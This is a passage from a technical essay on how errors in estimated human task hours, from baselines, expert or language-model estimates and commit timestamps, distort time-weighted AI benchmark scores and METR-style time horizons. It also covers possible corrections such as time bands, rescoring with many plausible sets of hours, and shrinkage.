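A score of 0.25 meant the solution needed small changes before METR could use it, and 0.75 meant it was usable apart from minor details. Issue 8 accounts for 57% of the maintainers' time on these four issues but only 32% of the contractors' time. Paying outsiders to redo a company's tickets could therefore replace one set of wrong weights with another. Four issues from one repository are a small sample, and outsiders are probably slowed less on tickets long enough for them to learn the codebase.

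Part of the slowdown is time that doesn't grow with the length of the task. METR watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. They also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten. An evaluator who uses baselines for small tickets should time the reading separately.

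If the aim is to recover the hours the team spent, colleagues of the original engineer are better than contractors for redoing the tickets. They must never have seen the ticket, and they must work from the code as it stood before the fix. Redoing sixty tickets that average five hours takes 300 hours of work, even if every attempt succeeds.

Cost is also a problem for METR, which has no baseline for most of its longer tasks and relies on researchers' estimates of the time instead. Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimation and baselining in an appendix to METR's November 2026 update. By then, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A person needs more than three working days for one attempt at a 27-hour task, so evaluators will probably rely on estimates for more and more of the long tasks.

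### Estimates by experts and language models

Expert estimates take less effort to collect than baselines but are noisier. For tasks with both, METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of about 4 of the baseline time. The standard deviation of the error on the log scale was 1.05, or a factor of 2.9, compared with a factor of 2.2 for a single baseline. The researchers made these estimates before anyone attempted the task. An expert who sees the finished change might do better or might be misled by how short it is.

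Experts also have to know whose time they are estimating. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that these estimates were too low for contractors, especially on the easiest issues. The annotators also chose from only four categories, which were under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, and over 4 hours. Even if an issue is correctly placed in the "1 to 4 hours" category, using the geometric midpoint of 2 hours as its estimate can be off by a factor of 2.

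Language models have the advantage that they can estimate every ticket in a set. The main test against recorded hours is Anthropic's Jira test, which also measured rank correlation:

| Estimate | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the work | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, title and description only | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten example tickets and their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

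The model's rank correlation was almost as high as that of the developers, who knew the code and how long similar tickets had taken. With 1,000 tickets, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.05, so the ten examples probably made little difference. The developers' lead on the log scale is too large to be chance, but part of it may have arisen because the tracked times come from worklogs, and a developer who forecast four hours may have been inclined to log four.

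The model tends to overestimate short tickets and underestimate long ones. This is partly unavoidable, because an estimator has to give the same time to tickets it can't tell apart, so its best guesses cluster around the typical time. If the log times follow a bell curve and the estimator uses its information as well as possible, a ticket that took k times the typical time gets an average estimate of k^(r²) times the typical time, where r is the correlation between estimated and actual times on the log scale. With r = 0.46, a ticket that took eight times the typical time gets an estimate of only 1.6 times the typical time. More information about each ticket might fix this, but a better prompt can't.

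Estimates can be consistent without being accurate. Anthropic tested different wordings of its prompt on 1,800 conversations, for example changing "employee with appropriate skills" to "skilled professional", and the estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on the log scale. That is about twice the correlation between Claude's estimates and tracked time on the Jira tickets.

Tests in 2026 used newer models but easier kinds of reference time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would actively work on a task. On 1,000 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, the estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty rating. The paper takes this as a sign that the model can tell simple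 tasks from complicated ones. But contest problems are short and completely specified, and the five fastest solvers are unlike typical engineers, so the result doesn't show that the estimates would be accurate in hours on a company's tickets.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested how well Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate task times on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates fell in too narrow a range, so they separated the longer categories poorly. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the models ordered the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. They had example times to calibrate on in both cases, so examples don't reliably remove either fault.

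Their own method estimates each task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it, then converts difficulty into hours using METR's tasks with known human times, rather than asking a model for a time. On Cybench, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and double the first recorded human solving time, although the test included only tasks that at least one model had solved.

This method can't supply weights for a time-weighted score, however well it predicts human times. A ticket would get more hours because AI systems fail it, so failures would count for more and the score would come out too low. The method could flag tickets whose estimated hours look odd for a person to check.

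### Which timestamp methods have been tested

Researchers have compared only two of the timestamp methods with measured working time: the 45-minute rule of Hochstein and colleagues, and Meta's Diff Authoring Time. Both use far denser records than a commit history. Google checked InSession against diaries, which are self-reports, though engineers kept them during a single day. The remaining methods have weaker support: survey answers for Robles and colleagues, interviews for Buchner and Riehle, simulated developers for Wright and Ziegler, and a plausibility limit for Stenzel.

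The session method with a two-hour limit and credit is the easiest to apply to old tickets, but it comes with no error measurement. Elapsed intervals have been checked only indirectly. Of the estimates here, only the language-model estimates in Anthropic's test were compared with recorded hours on a large number of tickets, and they don't use timestamps.

An evaluator who estimates hours from commits therefore can't take an error factor from the literature covered here. If checking 60 tickets is too much work, it's best to start with 15 of the longest, since they account for most of the hours. If the error factor is 2, exact reference times for those tickets would measure the bias on them to within a factor of about 1.5, which is enough to catch a method that halves their hours.

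## How errors in the hours change an AI system's score

The error in the AI system's score depends mostly on which tickets have errors in their hours. Checking the hours against reference times gives a bias and an error factor for the hours, but doesn't directly measure the error in the score.

### Five invented tickets

The five invented tickets below include the bug fix, listed at the full 7 hours that A and B spent on it. The AI system completes the three shortest tickets and fails the other two.

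| Invented ticket | AI system | True hours | Open-to-merge hours | Session estimate (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test repair | Completes | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Configuration change | Completes | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Results dashboard | Completes | 3 | 50 | 3 |
| Bug fix | Fails | 7 | 53 | 8 |
| Data-pipeline rewrite | Fails | 16 | 340 | 10 |
| Total | | 29 | 466 | 26 |
| Total for completed tickets | | 6 | 73 | 8 |
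| Time-weighted score | | 21% | 16% | 31% |

The AI system scores 60% when each ticket counts once and 21% when tickets are weighted by their true hours. Weighting by the session estimates gives a score ten points too high, and weighting by the open-to-merge intervals gives a score five points too low.

The accuracy of a method's total hours doesn't show how accurate its score will be. The sessions total 26 hours, close to the true 29, but the intervals give the more accurate score even though their total is 16 times too high.

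The session method overestimates the hours for the completed tickets by 33% and underestimates the hours for the failed tickets by 22%. The time it adds at the start of a session doubles the estimate for the one-hour test repair. It estimates 10 hours for the rewrite, which took 16, because much of the reading and debugging left no commits. Both errors make the tickets look more alike in size, which raises the score of a system that completes the small ones.

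The intervals are about 12 times the true hours on the completed tickets and 17 times on the failed ones, so the failed tickets get too much weight in the score. Nearly all of this error comes from the rewrite, which waited two weeks to merge. Without the rewrite, the true score would be 46% and the intervals would give 58%, which is too high because the small configuration change and the dashboard also waited a long time relative to their size. If the rewrite had merged after 227 hours instead of 340, the intervals would have given the true score of 21%.

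The session method's error is probably more predictable than the error from intervals, because an opening credit always adds proportionally more to small tickets, while the error from intervals can depend on how long one large ticket waited.

### What the errors do to a time-weighted score

Let R_c be the estimated hours of all completed tickets divided by their true hours, and R_f the same ratio for the failed tickets. If S is the true score, the estimated score is

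Ŝ = S × R_c / (S × R_c + (1 − S) × R_f)

This is easier to use when written as odds:

Ŝ / (1 − Ŝ) = b × S / (1 − S), where b = R_c / R_f

For the session estimates, b is 1.33 / 0.78 = 1.70. The true odds are 6 / 23 = 0.26, so the estimated odds are 0.26 × 1.70 = 0.44 and the score is 31%. For the intervals, b is 0.71, which gives a score of 16%. The formula also works when an evaluator runs each ticket several times. A ticket that the system completes in 40% of runs contributes 40% of its hours to R_c and 60% to R_f.

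A constant factor cancels, as it did for elapsed intervals, and leaves b at 1. Otherwise, the damage depends on b and on the true score:

| True score | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 | b = 1.25 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 17% | 24% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% | 92% | 95% |

Several faults of timestamp methods are likely to push b away from 1. AI systems probably fail more often on tickets that need long debugging or many training runs. Commits also miss the most work on these tickets, so b rises above 1 and the system's score is too high. Hours from recent tickets can have the opposite effect. If engineers used coding agents on the tickets that suit AI best, those tickets have too few hours and the score is too low.

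#### Random errors

Errors unrelated to the AI system's results affect R_c and R_f equally on average. They mostly cancel in a large set of tickets, but the set has to be larger than one might expect because a few long tickets account for most of the hours.

Suppose the true hours are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The spread factor, exp(σ), describes how much the tickets differ in length. With a spread factor of 4 and a median of 2 hours, about two thirds of the tickets take between 30 minutes and 8 hours, and the longest tenth account for about 54% of the total hours.

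A standard way to express the loss of precision is the effective number of tickets, the number of equally weighted tickets that would give an equally precise score:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For log-normal hours with mean log μ, the average of w is exp(μ + σ²/2) and the average of w² is exp(2μ + 2σ²). Putting these in gives

n_eff ≈ n² × exp(2μ + σ²) / (n × exp(2μ + 2σ²)) = n × exp(−σ²)

At a spread factor of 4, σ² is 1.92, so 100 tickets count as about 15. An independent error with an error factor of 2 adds 0.48 to the variance of the log weights, and 100 tickets then count as about 9. The formula gives slightly low counts for a set this small because its averages include rare giant tickets that most sets of 100 don't contain. A typical set with exact hours would count as roughly 20.

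Suppose the system has a 50% chance of solving each ticket, whatever its length. By the formula, the standard error of its score on 100 tickets is 5 points with equal weights, 13 points with the true hours as weights and 17 points with the estimated hours. Most of the increase comes from weighting by hours, and the rest comes from errors in the estimates.

The five invented tickets count as only 2.6 tickets. If the AI system had also completed the data-pipeline rewrite, its true score would have risen from 21% to 76%.

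#### Estimates that are too similar

Language models that see only a ticket's title and description compress the hours towards the typical time, and so does a large opening credit. If a ticket that took k times the typical time gets an estimate of k^γ times the typical time, with γ below 1, the weights are in effect wᵢ^γ. On the five invented tickets this gives:

| γ | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 (true hours) | 21% |
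| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.21 | 51% |
| 0 (equal weights) | 60% |

The value 0.21 is the square of 0.46, the correlation that Anthropic found between a model's estimates and tracked time. Estimates like those remove most of the effect of weighting by time. More tickets make the score more precise but don't remove this error.

### What the errors do to a time horizon

METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve for each AI system to its results on tasks of different lengths:

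P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds four times out of five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 0.6, it is about a tenth of h.

If every task time is 50% too long, an AI system's time horizon is also 50% too long, because the horizon is measured in hours. An evaluator who puts a company's tickets on a time-horizon chart therefore needs this bias to be small. An evaluator who only wants a time-weighted score can ignore it, because multiplying every task time by the same factor leaves that score unchanged.

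Random error has a less obvious effect, because the longest estimates tend to be too long and the shortest too short. If m is the typical true time and s is the standard deviation of the error on the log scale, a ticket's true distance from m is on average only a fraction λ of its estimated distance, also on the log scale:

λ = σ² / (σ² + s²)

The system reaches 50% where the average true log time equals the log of its real horizon. The horizon that the evaluator reads off, ĥ, is therefore given by

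ĥ / m = (h / m)^(1/λ)

With a spread factor of 4 and an error factor of 2, λ is 1.92 / 2.40 = 0.8. A system whose real horizon is 4 times the typical length appears to have a horizon of 4^1.25, or about 5.7, times that length. A real horizon of a quarter of the typical length appears to be about a sixth of it, and a horizon equal to the typical length is estimated correctly.

Random error also flattens the curve, which lowers the estimated 80% horizon. If the true 80% horizon in the same example is 0.4 times the typical length, the estimate is about 0.3 times that length. So for a strong system, the estimated 50% horizon is too long and the estimated 80% horizon is too short.

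The error is smaller when the tasks differ more in length. When task lengths have a spread factor of 10, a true horizon of 4 times the typical length is estimated at about 4.5 times. A company's tickets rarely range from seconds to weeks, so this error would be larger for horizons based on them than for horizons based on a benchmark built to cover many lengths.

Compressed estimates shift the horizon the other way. If γ is 0.5 and the estimates have no scatter, a horizon of 4 times the typical length is measured as 2 times the typical length. Real estimates are usually both compressed and scattered. If an estimator compresses exactly as much as its limited information justifies, tickets estimated at 5 hours average 5 hours on the log scale, and the 50% horizon is correct. The same estimates would still move a time-weighted score towards the unweighted one.

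| Error in the hours | Time-weighted score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Same factor on every ticket | No change | Off by that factor |
| Random | Less precise, about right on average | Too far from the typical length |
| Compressed, without scatter | Too close to the unweighted score | Too close to the typical length |
| Compressed as much as the information justifies | Too close to the unweighted score | About right |

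An error factor alone can't show whether a set of hours is good enough, because hours that work well for one measure may distort another.

### How current evaluations get and use task times

#### METR's time horizons

When METR lacks reliable human baselines, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who tested the tasks for quality, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Fithian reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in version Time Horizon 1.1 have an expert estimate. METR's announcement of that version says people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

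In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who works at METR, said it uses the geometric mean so that unusually slow people don't dominate a task's time. That is reasonable for a time horizon, but a time-weighted score adds up hours, so the arithmetic mean would suit it better. The choice only matters if people's times vary more on some tasks than on others.

In the January post on limitations, METR says that adding random noise to the baselines had minimal impact. The post is mainly about the trend, and task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000. ErnestScribbler likewise found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times did widen the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%.

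In March, METR looked at single models and found a larger effect on the strongest ones. It used a method called SIMEX, short for simulate and extrapolate:

1. Start from the noise that METR had measured in single attempts and in estimates. For a task with n successful attempts, METR divides the standard deviation of a single attempt by √n.
2. Add more noise of the same kind, in 200 simulated data sets for each noise level, and refit the horizons.
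3. Work out how the horizon grows with the noise.
4. Follow that trend backwards to the point where there would be no noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 h 38 min and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 h 16 min. The formula above predicts the direction of both changes. Models before Claude Opus 4.5 had shorter horizons, and their 50% figures barely changed.

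METR concludes that correcting for errors in the hours could lower the strongest models' horizons by anywhere from 0% to 60%. When it added about as much noise as it thinks the data already contains, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. In a cruder test, counting every task above 8 hours as 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than these errors, since it often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions.

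Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, revising the human time estimates for 26 of them. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. New tasks, revised times and random variation contributed to these shifts, as did a change in testing software to a small degree, so they don't measure the effect of the revised times alone.

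Some reanalyses leave out error in the human times. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* treats these times as known, which it says makes its intervals too narrow. Fithian's reanalysis also assumes that the times are measured well, and examines how closely they track difficulty for AI systems.

METR warns that its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Its November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

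#### BRIDGE and ExpertCrowd-SWE

BRIDGE, a method by Liu and colleagues, infers human task times from AI results. They calibrated it on 170 METR tasks by fitting a straight line that predicts the log of human time from a task's difficulty for AI systems. The line explains 81% of the variation in log human time, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the predicted time by about 2.26.

Because BRIDGE predicts human time, random errors in METR's times scatter the points around the line but don't tilt it on average. This partly protects BRIDGE from the outward push that affects ordinary time horizons. A constant bias carries over in full, as would a tendency to guess too high on long tasks. Liu and colleagues tested sensitivity to a different input, the AI results. They removed up to 70% of these and found that the difficulty estimates still correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

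*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting every task equally instead of using human times. Engineers wrote its 100 tasks for codebases they know, and each of seven models attempted every task five times. The 95% interval for a model's score was ±3.3 to ±5.5 points when it allowed for the choice of tasks, but only ±0.4 to ±1.9 when it covered just the variation between runs. Rerunning a system on the same tickets therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few tickets.

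Weighting tasks by time can also make scores less precise. If the 100 tasks had log-normal hours with a spread factor of 4, unrelated to the scores, the intervals would be about 2.6 times as wide. Claude Fable 5.1 led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At 2.6 times the width, that interval would include zero, so the benchmark could no longer separate the two models, even if the hours were measured perfectly.

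#### Whether anyone uses reconstructed hours

None of these evaluations takes its hours from commit, review or tracker timestamps. METR and BRIDGE use timed attempts and estimates, and ExpertCrowd-SWE uses no hours. But public benchmarks are weak evidence of what AI companies do with their internal tickets. Reconstructed hours would suit those tickets best, because the company already has the timestamps and people are seldom paid to redo the work.

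An evaluator with internal tickets should also check whether human time is related to the AI system's success. In its January post, METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between task price and model success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance work. Fithian cites a 2026 study that found human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If human time and AI success are unrelated, errors that depend only on a ticket's length add noise to a time-weighted score but don't bias it. A time horizon would mean little in that case, even if the hours were accurate.

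### Limiting the damage

#### Report results by time band

The simplest remedy is to sort the tickets into broad bands and report the success rate in each. For the five invented tickets, the session estimates put every ticket on the correct side of a four-hour line. The AI system then scores three out of three on tickets of up to four hours and zero out of two on longer ones. An error in the hours changes these scores only if it moves a ticket across the line. The open-to-merge intervals would put four of the five tickets above four hours.

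Bands need to be wide compared with the errors. If each band covers a factor of 4, such as 1 to 4 hours and 4 to 16, and the error factor is 2, about 39% of tickets land in the wrong band, although fewer than 1% miss by more than one band. If each band covers a factor of 16, about 20% land in the wrong band. These figures assume that the true times are spread evenly across each band on a log scale. Misplaced tickets make success seem to fall more gently with length than it really does.

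Bands are less useful as weights, because an evaluator would have to give each band a typical number of hours. This is hardest for the open-ended top band, which contains most of the hours. It is better to estimate the hours of the longest tickets one by one.

#### Rescore with many plausible sets of hours

An evaluator can also multiply each ticket's estimate by a random error, recalculate the score, and repeat this a thousand times. If the errors are independent with an error factor of 2, the session estimates for the five invented tickets give scores between roughly 10% and 65% in 95% of the repetitions. This range includes the true score of 21%, but its width shows how uncertain a score based on five tickets can be.

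Assuming that all errors are independent, however, understates the uncertainty in the score, because some errors, most importantly the error in the opening credit, affect all tickets together. Each draw should use one opening credit for all tickets, chosen from the range that the team's engineers reported, and then add the independent errors.

The draws also don't remove bias. They add new errors to hours that already contain some, so they center on about 31%, the score from the session estimates. SIMEX is meant to correct for the existing errors by extrapolating back to zero error, but if METR's wide range for the strongest models is typical, the corrected figure is too uncertain to replace the original.

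#### Calibrate the hours

Another remedy, which statisticians call shrinkage, is to pull unreliable estimates towards the typical time, m. The evaluator replaces an estimate ŵ with m × (ŵ / m)^λ. When λ is 0.8, an estimate of 16 times the typical time becomes 9.2 times, and the horizon that was measured as 5.7 times the typical time goes back to 4 times.

Each ticket can have its own λ, depending on where its hours came from. With a spread factor of 4 and METR's noise figures, λ is 0.93 for a task with four timed attempts and 0.64 for a task with only an expert's estimate. Hours recorded as 16 times the typical time would become 13 times with the timed attempts and 5.8 times with only the estimate.

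Shrinkage suits time horizons but can make a time-weighted score worse. Random errors in the weights roughly cancel, but the error from shrinking the weights towards each other does not. With λ = 0.8, the score on the five invented tickets would tend towards 27% instead of the true 21%. Shrinkage does make the score more precise. Under the log-normal formula, 100 tickets with an error factor of 2 would count as about 22 tickets instead of 9. The added precision might justify shrinkage for a small set, but the score would then favor systems that complete short tickets.

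For a time-weighted score, it is better to correct the completed and failed tickets separately:

S = (Ŵ_c / R_c) / (Ŵ_c / R_c + Ŵ_f / R_f)

Ŵ_c and Ŵ_f are the total estimated hours of the completed and failed tickets. R_c and R_f are calculated from the tickets with reference times, which are reweighted first if the evaluator sampled them by band. On the five invented tickets, the correction changes the session totals from 8 to 6 hours for completed tickets and from 18 to 23 hours for failed tickets, giving a score of 21%. The correction is exact here only because the true hours of all five tickets are known.

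With 30 checked tickets in each group and an error factor of 2, each ratio is known to within a factor of about 1.3 at best, and b to within a factor of about 1.4. A score of 50% would then be uncertain by about 9 points either way. The correction is worth making if the measured b is well outside that range, for example 2, but not if it is 1.2. The evaluator has to recalculate the ratios for each AI system, since a stronger system completes tickets that a weaker one failed, but can use the same reference times for all of them.

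#### Publish the unweighted score too

Evaluators should publish the unweighted score next to a time-weighted one, because the gap between them helps show how much the weighted score depends on the hours. If a system does equally well in every time band, the two scores should be close in a large set, and errors in the hours can have little effect. A gap like the one between 60% and 31% means that the weighted score depends heavily on the hours.

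The gap may also indicate which way the weighted score is wrong. If the check shows that the estimates are compressed, the true weighted score is probably further from the unweighted score, which in this example means below 31%. When the weights are intervals, a single long wait can reverse the direction, so the gap doesn't indicate which way the score is wrong.

Studies of time horizons already normally compare results under several weightings. Fithian compared statistical models with every task counting equally, with every family of similar tasks counting equally, and with a compromise between the two. The new models outperformed the existing one under all three, which is more convincing than a lead under one.

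If confidentiality allows, the most useful addition is a table with each ticket's estimated hours, the source of the estimate and the AI system's result, so that others can apply their own weights. Outsiders could test METR's horizons only because it publishes its analysis code and data. Even so, ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time, and asked METR for it.
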